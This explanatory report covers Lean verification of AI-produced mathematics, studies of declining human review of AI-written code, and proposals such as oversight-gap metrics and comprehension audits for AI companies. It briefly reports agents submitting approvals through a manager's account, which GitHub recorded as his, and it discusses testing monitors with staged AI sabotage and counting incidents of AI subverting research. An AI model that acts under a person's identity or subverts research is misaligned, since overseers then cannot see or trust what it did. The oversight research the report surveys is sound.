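Machine checking finds errors in human work too. Quanta Magazine reports that the company Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while translating the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. The original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no person had fully understood it.

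A Lean proof does not show who had the idea. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents wrote about 13 million lines of code to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. The Riemann hypothesis proof is about 17 million lines. The two would look similar in a count of AI-written lines, although only the Riemann hypothesis proof is a new result.

The kernel also doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, but mistakenly adds the condition that the number is less than 5. No number meets both conditions, so the statement is trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof of it. Such mistakes are a real risk when AI translates statements into formal language. Quanta Magazine describes Meta's May 2026 attempt to formalise 26 textbooks as riddled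 with errors, but reports that experts were satisfied with the later work by Anthropic and Axiom.

People can usually check the statement much faster than the proof. OpenAI released ten results in August, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader needs to compare only twelve formal statements with the originals, instead of reading 249 pages. The files were marked "agent-reviewed", so people still had to make that comparison. The formal statement of the October result about zeros above 7/8 leaves little room for a mistake, because it is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. But when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the original problems.

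The check on the Riemann hypothesis was more thorough. Torres lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proofs, had posed eight days before the release. The questions were whether the theorem written in Lean means the same as the one mathematicians know, whether Lean accepts the code without errors, whether the code ends in that theorem, and whether the proof depends on a flaw in Lean's kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran checks corresponding to all four and announced "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

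### Whether anyone understands the new results

Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not yet why. Alpöge released no paper explaining the proof. He first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the real length is about 60,000 pages. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. Alpöge suspects that much of the proof is unnecessary, so a readable version could be far shorter.

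Smaller results can be hard to absorb too. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs between 17 September and 8 October. One respondent's project had stalled for several weeks because of a closely related paper that was fully AI-generated. They couldn't understand the statement of its main theorem, and none of its human authors could explain it clearly. Another respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks that they could cross safely without knowing why anyone had built it there. This respondent wrote that before AI, mathematicians could usually ask someone who had worked through the argument.

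Others said that AI helped them understand mathematics. One said they could read papers much faster because they no longer had to wait for an adviser to answer questions. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random selection of about half the comments, which shows the range of experiences but not how common each one is.

Some comments also show why records of AI's contribution are unreliable. One respondent found it hard to say whether an idea came purely from AI or emerged from discussing the problem with it. Another had papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs AI had discovered, and considered these papers good for their CV but was not proud of them. A third believed that people did not truthfully disclose how much they used AI.

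In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematicians should care less about who owns a result and more about who can understand and explain it. They propose that hiring committees rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination than on papers alone. This might also make the record of who found a proof more accurate, since mathematicians would have less to lose by admitting that AI found it.

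But explaining the new results takes people, and 69.9 percent of survey respondents said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. The survey spread through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so it may have attracted people with strong views. Nearly everyone answered before the October release, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Respondents disagreed about whether explaining AI's proofs would be a good job. One expected teaching and exposition to offer better job security, while another thought a career reduced to digesting proofs would not be very pleasant. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI.

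## Are people still reviewing the code? Open-source AI projects, 2024 to 2026

A computer can confirm that a Lean proof is correct even if nobody has read it, but most software can't be checked this way, so programmers read each other's changes before merging them. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured whether people in open-source AI projects still do this. They found that people review about the same share of ordinary changes as in early 2024 but write far fewer comments per line. Most of that drop comes from changes getting longer, though the researchers take it as a sign of reduced attention, which supports their proposal to audit whether developers understand their own code.

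### What the study counted

The study covers 2,135 GitHub projects from 224 organisations. It includes every public project from 179 AI developers, but only the AI projects from 45 broader organisations such as Google and Microsoft. It leaves out organisations with almost no visible AI-written code, because their tools or merging habits might hide it.

Bodkin and colleagues compare a baseline quarter, the first of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. The projects merged about 54,000 pull requests in the baseline quarter and 162,000 in the last one. The researchers count only what happened in the first eight weeks after a pull request opened, so that older pull requests don't have longer to collect reviews.

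The review rate is the share of merged pull requests that at least one person other than the author formally reviewed. The comment rate is the number of comments these reviewers left on specific lines, per thousand lines added or deleted. It covers only pull requests that a person reviewed, and counts at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request.

By the second quarter of 2026, 17 percent of pull requests showed signs of AI use. The median amount of code submitted by 337 regular contributors also rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700, an increase of 183 percent.

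### The share of changes that people review

Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts in a separate group because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They call these accounts "fleet operators" and associate them with automation, but selected them by volume alone. The table compares them with all other accounts. Its last two columns are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

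| Group | Review rate | Comments per 1,000 lines | Lines per reviewed pull request | Comments per reviewed pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, early 2024 | 78% | 3.96 | 366 | 1.45 |
| No detected AI, June 2026 | 79% | 1.82 | 603 | 1.10 |
| Detected AI, June 2026 | 71% | 1.44 | 772 | 1.11 |
| High-volume accounts, early 2024 | 49% | 1.8 | 228 | 0.42 |
| High-volume accounts, June 2026 | 20% | 0.80 | 732 | 0.59 |

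The review rate for work without detected AI stayed near 80 percent throughout. The rate for AI work was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core programmers instead of their number of pull requests. With that weighting, both rates were 78 percent in June 2026.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A large project with ten core programmers reviews 80 percent of its changes, and a small project with one reviews 40 percent. The large project merges 100 AI changes and 900 others, while the small one merges 100 of each. Together they review 60 percent of the AI changes and 76 percent of the others, even though each project reviews both kinds at the same rate. If each project is weighted by its number of core programmers, both rates are 76 percent. The gap in the real data may likewise come from AI work being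 concentrated in projects that review less of everything.

The review rate for high-volume accounts declined more clearly, and was below 30 percent from February 2026 onwards. It fell less in the 332 projects that were active in every quarter, where it was 44 percent in June. Much of the decline therefore comes from projects that were new or only sometimes active.

These accounts' share of the merged pull requests in the comparison also grew, from 5 to 15 percent. Across all the groups combined, the share of merged pull requests that another person reviewed therefore fell from 76 percent in early 2024 to 68 percent in June 2026, though the rate for work without detected AI barely changed. The number merged without that review rose from about 4,000 a month to 16,000, partly because the study covers more active projects in 2026.

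A steady review rate is also weak evidence of careful reading, since a reviewer can approve a change with one click. Outside the high-volume accounts, a person commented on a specific line in only 20 to 26 percent of merged pull requests.

### Longer changes lower the comment rate

By June 2026 the comment rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for AI work and 46 percent for the rest. It fell by similar amounts in the projects that were active throughout, so new projects don't explain the drop. The length of the changes explains much more:

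comments per 1,000 lines = 1,000 × comments per change / lines per change

If a reviewer leaves two comments on a 400-line change, the rate is 5 comments per thousand lines. If changes double to 800 lines and the reviewer still leaves two comments on each, the rate halves to 2.5.

The average reviewed pull request grew by 65 percent for work without detected AI, and for AI work it was more than twice the early 2024 length. If people had still written 1.45 comments per pull request, longer pull requests alone would have lowered the comment rate to 61 percent of the baseline for work without detected AI and to 47 percent for AI work. The rest of the decline comes from people writing about a quarter fewer comments per pull request, a drop that was almost the same in both groups.

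The study also counts generated files and files copied from other projects, up to 20,000 lines per pull request. Ten 100-line changes with one comment each have a rate of 10 comments per thousand lines. If one of them also adds a 10,000-line generated file, the rate falls to 0.9, even though the reviewers did the same work.

People wrote about 37,000 of these comments in June 2026, roughly twice the monthly number in early 2024, but the comments were spread over almost five times as many lines of code. The figures don't show that people spend less time reviewing. Reviewing more code in the same time could still be dangerous, though, because someone with the same hour for twice as much code has to skim or skip some of it.

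### AI use that the study can't see

The group without detected AI almost certainly contains a lot of AI work, since many tools leave no trace. Even contributors with no detected AI use submitted 2.3 times as much code as in early 2024. The comment rate for work without detected AI had already fallen to 72 percent of the baseline by October 2025, when only about 3 percent of pull requests had traces of AI.

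*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that at one start-up, only 229 of 657 pull requests associated with agents carried an explicit AI mark. Manji also reports that agents submitted approvals through a manager's account, and that GitHub recorded these approvals as the manager's own.

Undetected AI work makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose AI writes 500 of 1,000 changes and leaves a mark on 170 of them, and that people review 80 percent of human changes but 60 percent of AI ones. The unmarked group then contains 500 human changes and 330 AI ones, so its review rate is 72 percent and the measured gap is 12 percentage points instead of 20. This could also explain why the comment rates of the two groups converged, though reviewers with too much to read may also be commenting less on all changes.

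### Review by AI tools

Bodkin and colleagues exclude reviews by known AI accounts from their figures. If an AI reviewer has already pointed out the obvious mistakes, people have less to comment on, so the number of human comments can fall without the code getting less scrutiny.

AI code review tools are now common. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that more than 12,000 organisations run its AI reviewer on every pull request. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after it introduced its AI reviewer. People still decide whether to approve the pull requests. Both companies sell these tools, and more comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers catch more of the serious errors.

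The best evidence on whether AI review replaces human review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set its engineers a target of doubling the number of pull requests they merged, and by April 2026 it labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

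The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent. This measure doesn't divide by lines, so longer changes can't lower it arithmetically. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, which should have given reviewers more to comment on. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

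He and his colleagues found no sudden loss of quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-labelled work with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse checks would miss many defects, including any that nobody had found yet.

### Whether other studies agree

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the problems of comparing different projects by following the same 400 people, who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent between each person's earlier and later reviews. Comments per review fell by 22 percent from their first tenth of reviews to their last.

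Yu and colleagues think reviewers were getting used to approving agents' work. One of their reasons is that approval of human work in the same projects fell over those months. But they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, more approvals and fewer comments could be a reasonable response.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in 2,860 projects. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 12 percent in February 2026, close to the 14 percent for humans' pull requests. The studies disagree partly because they define review differently. Agarwal and colleagues count a change as reviewed even if its author was the only person in the discussion, whereas Bodkin and colleagues require someone else to take part.

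In an average project, the author was the only person involved in reviewing 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5 percent of human ones. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if the agent counts as the author, because the person who gave it the task can then count as an independent reviewer. It gets much less if the agent is only a tool, because that person is then checking their own work.

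*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. People took part in reviewing about 30 percent of each kind, which fits the finding that the gap disappears once projects are weighted differently. But about a quarter of the comments people made on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed test. A count of human comments can therefore include many that aren't criticism of the code.

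Agents' pull requests are sometimes reviewed less often than human ones. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that, in one group of contributors without special privileges, 63.6 percent of agents' pull requests received outside review, compared with 82.7 percent of human ones.

Maintainers, the people who run a project, also don't accept agents' work automatically. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes meant to make software run faster, and found that projects merged 40 percent of agents' pull requests and 79 percent of people's. Among pull requests that somebody had approved, the rates were 95 percent for agents and 94 percent for people. Part of the overall gap comes from people merging their own work without approval. In one project, other people had approved 72 of the agents' 169 pull requests and 17 of the 162 human ones, and human authors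 merged 136 of their own without approval.

If reviewers were missing more mistakes in agents' code, programmers should have to correct it more often later. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tested this by following lines of code after merging. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), that study found that agents' lines lasted about as long as human ones. But at any given time, a surviving agent line was 1.49 times as likely as a human one to be changed by a bug fix.

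Rahman and colleagues then tried several published methods on their own data and found that this result depends on how researchers identify bug fixes. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgements, while LLM classifiers agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other. Results also depend on whether each line of code is treated as independent evidence. When it was, 15 of 22 analyses showed programmers changing code by the agent Devin sooner than human code. Only three did after accounting for one commit being able to change many lines in the same project.

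The studies agree fairly well that people comment less than they used to, but they disagree on whether people review AI work less often than human work and whether people have to correct it more.

### How far this applies to AI companies

Open projects differ from AI companies in ways that could affect review. Volunteers often review code from strangers, while company staff mostly review colleagues' work under pressure to release it. Anthropic attributes more than 80 percent of its merged code to Claude, far above the 17 percent of pull requests with traceable AI use in the open projects. Bodkin and colleagues also note that incentives to hide AI use differ between the two.

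The company that He and colleagues studied is probably more like the AI companies than the open projects are, since its staff had unlimited access to AI tools and used them for most of their code. People there stopped reviewing a substantial share of changes altogether, so the steady review rate in open projects may overstate how much review still happens at the AI companies.

The public evidence from those companies is mostly anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite the creator of Claude Code, who described a development process at Anthropic that relies on automatic reviews and involves people only for exceptions. Neither statement shows how much code people at the two companies still read.

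## Which measurements would give early warning

To act before something goes wrong, a company or regulator needs a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the harm occurs. Review counts come too late for this because they measure how carefully people checked code that is already in use. Most of the proposed indicators are for AI companies that use AI in their own research, but much of the reasoning applies to other technical work.

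### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding a research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI's output for errors. By this definition, an engineer isn't overseeing a change if she approves it without understanding it, because her control isn't informed, or if she could understand it but never looks at it, because she isn't exercising control.

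The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much people achieve. The need grows if AI makes more mistakes, produces more work or takes part in higher-stakes decisions. How much people achieve depends on their expertise, time and tools, but a company can have all of these and still skip checks to save money.

Suppose a laboratory's work needs 1,000 hours of checking a month and gets 900. A year later, agents have tripled the output, so the work needs 3,000 hours and gets 1,500. People are doing two-thirds more checking, but the gap has grown from 100 hours to 1,500. Nobody can state the need in hours, partly because people disagree about how much delay a given amount of safety is worth. Chan and colleagues therefore look at whether the need is rising or falling rather than at its absolute level.

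### Why AI's share is a poor alarm

An alarm that goes off when AI writes half of a company's code changes can miss companies where nobody reviews the AI's work. For example, suppose two companies each merge 1,000 changes a month. At the first, AI writes 800 of them, and an engineer reads every change and can explain what it does. At the second, AI writes 200, and nobody reads those before merging them. The alarm would go off only at the first company.

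AI's share of research work can also rise very little when the most important change happens. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could automate almost all of AI research while one human task, such as choosing its direction, still limited the pace. Automating that task might raise AI's share only from 97 to 100 percent, but research could then speed up dramatically, and no step would require a person to understand the work.

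### Fourteen proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI companies and rate how feasible each would be to collect:

| Metric | What it is evidence of | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI research tasks | Automation, AI progress | High |
| AI compared with people and mixed teams on those tasks | Automation, AI progress, oversight needed | Moderate |
| Share of staged sabotage that oversight systems catch | Oversight capacity | Low to moderate |
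| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating or sabotage | Oversight needed | High |
| Fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Automation, AI progress | Moderate to high |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Automation, AI progress, oversight capacity | High |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Automation, oversight needed and achieved | Low to moderate |
| How researchers spend their time | Automation, oversight achieved | Moderate |
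| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Oversight needed and achieved | Low to moderate |
| Real incidents of AI subverting research | Oversight needed | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Automation, AI progress, oversight capacity and achieved | Moderate to high |
| How the company divides its computing power | Automation | Moderate to high |
| Computing's share of research spending | Automation | High |
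| Actions AI may take without approval | Automation, oversight needed | Moderate to high |

Only four of the 14 metrics are evidence of how much oversight people achieve, and none of those four has the top feasibility rating. Companies could therefore publish many of these figures without showing how well anyone checks the work. None of the 14 directly tests whether staff understand the work.

### Grading the candidates

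A good warning indicator should change early, measure checking or understanding, be hard to game, be verifiable by outsiders, and have a threshold at which somebody must act. Without a threshold, a company can watch a number get worse for years and never decide that it is too bad. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic publish many figures about AI's role in their research, but that neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

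The table grades eight candidates. The grades are rough judgements, based largely on the limitations that Chan and colleagues and Bodkin and colleagues describe.

| Indicator | Early | Tracks checking or understanding | Hard to game | Outsiders can verify | Threshold | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the work | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | People may check a high share well and a low share badly |
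| Human review time and coverage | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | A reviewer can approve with one click |
| AI work that only AI has judged | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Shows where no person looked |
| How often people intervene | Partly | No | No | No | No | Falls if AI improves or if people stop watching |
| Defects by level of review and time to discovery | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Defects can take months to appear |
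| Actions AI may take without approval | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| How researchers spend their time | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | An hour of review can be careful or careless |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Staff may understate AI's role |

The share of AI work that only AI has judged gives the best early warning, because it combines who made something with who checked it. It can differ greatly from AI's share of the checking. Papers at ICLR 2026 had about four reviews each, so if AI wrote 21 percent of the reviews and these were spread at random, only about 1 paper in 500 would have had nothing but AI reviews. A company could set a threshold of zero on this measure for its riskiest changes, but one careless human approval is enough to take a change out of the count.

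Permissions also give early warning, because a company usually decides what an agent may do before the agent does it. A rule that no agent may start a large training run without a person's approval provides both a measurement and a limit. But Chan and colleagues warn that managers may grant exceptions easily or approval may be a formality. An auditor could compare the written rules with the records of what agents did.

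To track defects, Chan and colleagues suggest randomly sampling AI's output and recording who reviewed each item, how much AI helped with the review, and when any fault was found. Recent work will look cleaner because its faults have had less time to surface, so a company should count only those found within a fixed period, such as the first eight weeks. It should also expect many defects in its most heavily reviewed work if people review the riskiest changes most carefully. Randomly assigning extra review to some changes would give a fairer comparison.

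Software that classifies what is on researchers' screens could measure how they spend their time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this raises privacy concerns and misses thinking done away from the computer. Each time managers made a high-stakes decision to approve a training run or release a model, a short survey would record whether AI supplied the options, did the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI's role in such decisions grew while defects in its work became more common.

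Companies hold most of this information. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from AI companies, government and academia. It reports that outsiders depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" disclosures. Legal reporting duties could help, but some participants with government experience worried that companies' lawyers would then restrict what staff now share informally. Companies could give detailed figures to the government and more general ones to the public.

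### When people intervene less often

Toner and colleagues list the frequency of human review or intervention as a rough sign of how large and sophisticated a task AI can take on. As with OpenAI's figures on interventions, though, a falling rate could mean that agents have improved or that people are paying less attention.

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and makes a serious mistake in 20 of them. People watch every task and catch 80 percent of the mistakes, so they intervene 16 times. Six months later, they intervene only eight times:

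| | Tasks with a mistake | Mistakes people catch | Mistakes they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Later, if the agent has improved | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Later, if people watch only half the tasks | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The intervention rate halves in both cases, but the number of missed mistakes halves if the agent has improved and triples if people have stopped watching. The company could tell the two cases apart by having someone carefully recheck a random sample of the tasks in which nobody intervened. In this example, about 2 percent of those tasks would contain a mistake in the first case, compared with 13 percent in the second.

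A high intervention rate isn't proof of understanding either. Bodkin and colleagues point out that people may intervene only because the output is visibly wrong. Someone could intervene ten times by telling an agent that the program still crashes, without reading a line of its code.

### Whether using AI weakens understanding

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. Fifty-two programmers did two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

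Anthropic, which supported the research, reports average quiz scores of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average. The largest gap was in debugging, which people need to find faults in AI's code. A likely reason is that the AI group got less practice, since the median programmer ran into three errors without AI and only one with it.

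Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four people had it write all the code and averaged 39 percent. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86 percent. The lowest average, 24 percent, came from four people who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code. These groups are far too small for the exact scores to mean much, but the first two show how people could differ widely in understanding even though AI's share of their code would be about the same.

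The experiment lasted about an hour and used an old chat model, GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect because they leave people with even less to do. The experiment also measured how well people learn something new, so it can't show whether experts lose understanding they already have.

Other evidence also suggests the effect depends on how people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews controlled experiments in which AI raised people's immediate performance while their later performance without it stayed flat or fell. The results varied substantially with the design of the interaction. The review warns that existing data mostly show people using skills they already have, so they could miss a decline in how many new skills people acquire. It does not conclude that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

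In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site that doesn't enforce limits on AI use, and linked them to the entrants in two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results are consistent with the competitions admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead of practising. Two programmers can therefore produce equally good work with AI but differ in skill, and a supervised test without AI can help tell them apart.

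*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. Of these, 37 percent described using AI to take on work that had previously been beyond them, and some developers reported learning new skills with it. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI tools, and people who complete harder work with AI may overestimate how much of it they could explain alone. Still, the results are a reason to test understanding directly instead of assuming that heavy AI use has destroyed it.

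### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone responsible for overseeing AI needs a minimum understanding of the task, which the paper calls the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. That person must be able to find errors in plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and ask for help. Being strong in one of these abilities doesn't make up for lacking another. Programmers, for example, must be able to explain what their software assumes and how it could fail, but they don't have to memorise syntax.

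Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight often fails suddenly. While the AI is working normally, it makes up for whatever its users no longer understand, so the tests pass and the work gets done. When something unfamiliar goes wrong, nobody can work out which assumption failed. More reliable AI could make this worse by giving people less practice at finding and correcting mistakes.

This position paper argues that collapse would be sudden, but it doesn't measure one or give a number for the threshold. If the argument is right, counts of output and defects could look healthy until shortly before a serious failure, so a company would have to test people's understanding while everything still seemed to be working. For software, Lin and colleagues suggest planting a bug and asking the person responsible to diagnose it without AI.

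### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a formal version of such tests, called the comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or software and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The work might be a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. A single piece of work may consist of hundreds of code changes.

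Auditors first study the work, then give the team short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. Different people can answer different questions, as long as somebody understands each important part. The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, the code and the reasons for their decisions, and to know the results well. They don't have to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the field already knows.

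The grades are pass, conditional pass and fail, and one critical gap is enough to fail. After a fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything and force the company to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, and the company may not punish individuals for a poor result. If a meeting is late, the work is on hold until it takes place.

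The audits test whether a team understands its work, not the quality of the research. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with two fictional cases written with AI. One team describes its design well but fails on a follow-up question. Another passes despite having taken a shortcut to meet a deadline, because its members understand the system and what work they postponed.

Comprehension audits do well on most of the five tests. They measure understanding directly, could reveal a loss of it before a failure, and have a clear threshold for action. Outsiders can run them if the company gives them enough access.

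### How many audits are enough

If 10 percent of contributions would fail an audit, a randomly chosen one has a 90 percent chance of passing. The chance that all of *n* audited contributions pass is 0.9ⁿ, so:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

With 22 audits, 0.9²² is about 0.10, which leaves a 90 percent chance of finding a failure. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits are necessary for other failure rates:

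| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 audits | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 audits | 9 | 17 |

A few dozen audits could therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, even at a company with thousands of contributions. But they are much less useful for finding rare, dangerous gaps. Auditors would have to look for those in work that seems risky, for example because the records of people's sessions with agents contain little evidence that anyone inspected the output. Some audits should still be random, since the failure rate in work chosen for its risk would overstate how common the problem is.

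The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60 percent, the chance that 22 audits find one falls from 90 to 74 percent, and 38 audits would be needed to bring it back to 90 percent. Even more could be needed if auditors chose several contributions from the same team, because those would tend to pass or fail together.

Even if all 22 teams pass, the true failure rate could be as high as about 13 percent. The audits would need to continue, with results combined over time, before a company could show that failures were rare.

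### Objections to audits

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. That is roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 per audit, and 150 hours of the company's, or about seven per audit. These figures leave out the time the company would spend training the auditors and giving them access. The cost to the company seems small compared with what it spends on research. A shortage of auditors may be the bigger problem, because they need to know the subject as well as the people they question do, and few independent organisations have that expertise.

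Teams might also cram before the meeting or secretly use AI during it. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 percent of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway. About a quarter still did after stricter instructions, and the problem stopped only when the researchers moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. An unsupervised online quiz would be a poor substitute for a live meeting. Short notice and follow-up questions make cramming harder, and auditors can ask for records that show what the team understood when it approved the work. The ban on punishing individuals also gives people less reason to cheat.

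An auditor who depends on the company for money or access may be reluctant to fail anyone. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest remedy is mandatory audits by outsiders whom the company doesn't choose. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to admit outside evaluators, but neither has agreed to let them test staff understanding.

The most serious weakness of comprehension audits is that nobody has tried one at an AI company. Two auditors might grade the same team differently, so the proposed pilot would have them grade separately and aim for at least 90 percent agreement. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that finding no gaps in understanding could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits missed problems.

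A control group could help separate those possibilities. Auditors could question both the real teams and people who had no part in the work but had spent two days studying it, without knowing who belonged to which group. If the auditors passed most of the control group, the audit would be too easy to cram for. If they failed most of the control group and passed the real teams, a clean result would be much stronger evidence.

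### How AI could strengthen oversight

AI could also narrow the oversight gap. Chan and colleagues note that if AI takes over routine coding, people have more time for checking. AI agents leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can monitor them constantly, which human employees wouldn't accept. AI may also come to make fewer errors than people, which would reduce the need for oversight. Companies can test automated monitors by staging misbehaviour and counting how often the monitors catch it.

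Chan and colleagues compare this with the move to higher-level programming languages. Most programmers no longer read machine code, yet they can build more complex software that does roughly what they intend. The analogy is weaker for AI agents, because the programs that translate code follow fixed rules and rarely make mistakes, whereas an agent has to interpret what a person wants.

These benefits also depend on how people use the time they save. If researchers spend it producing more work or making AI more capable, the need for oversight could grow faster than the supply.

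Bodkin and colleagues accept AI as an aid to reviewers but argue that it can't replace human understanding until somebody shows that AI review is adequate. The disagreement is partly about how anyone could show that, since people who no longer understand the work can't easily judge whether an AI reviewer is missing important errors. But if AI's work eventually becomes too complex for any expert to follow, requiring human understanding would mean giving up that work or accepting much slower progress.

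Audits could help answer part of this question by measuring whether AI tools improve people's understanding. A company could give a randomly chosen half of its teams an AI tool that explains and checks agents' code, then audit all the teams. If the teams with the tool understood more of their work while producing just as much, the tool would have increased the company's capacity for oversight.
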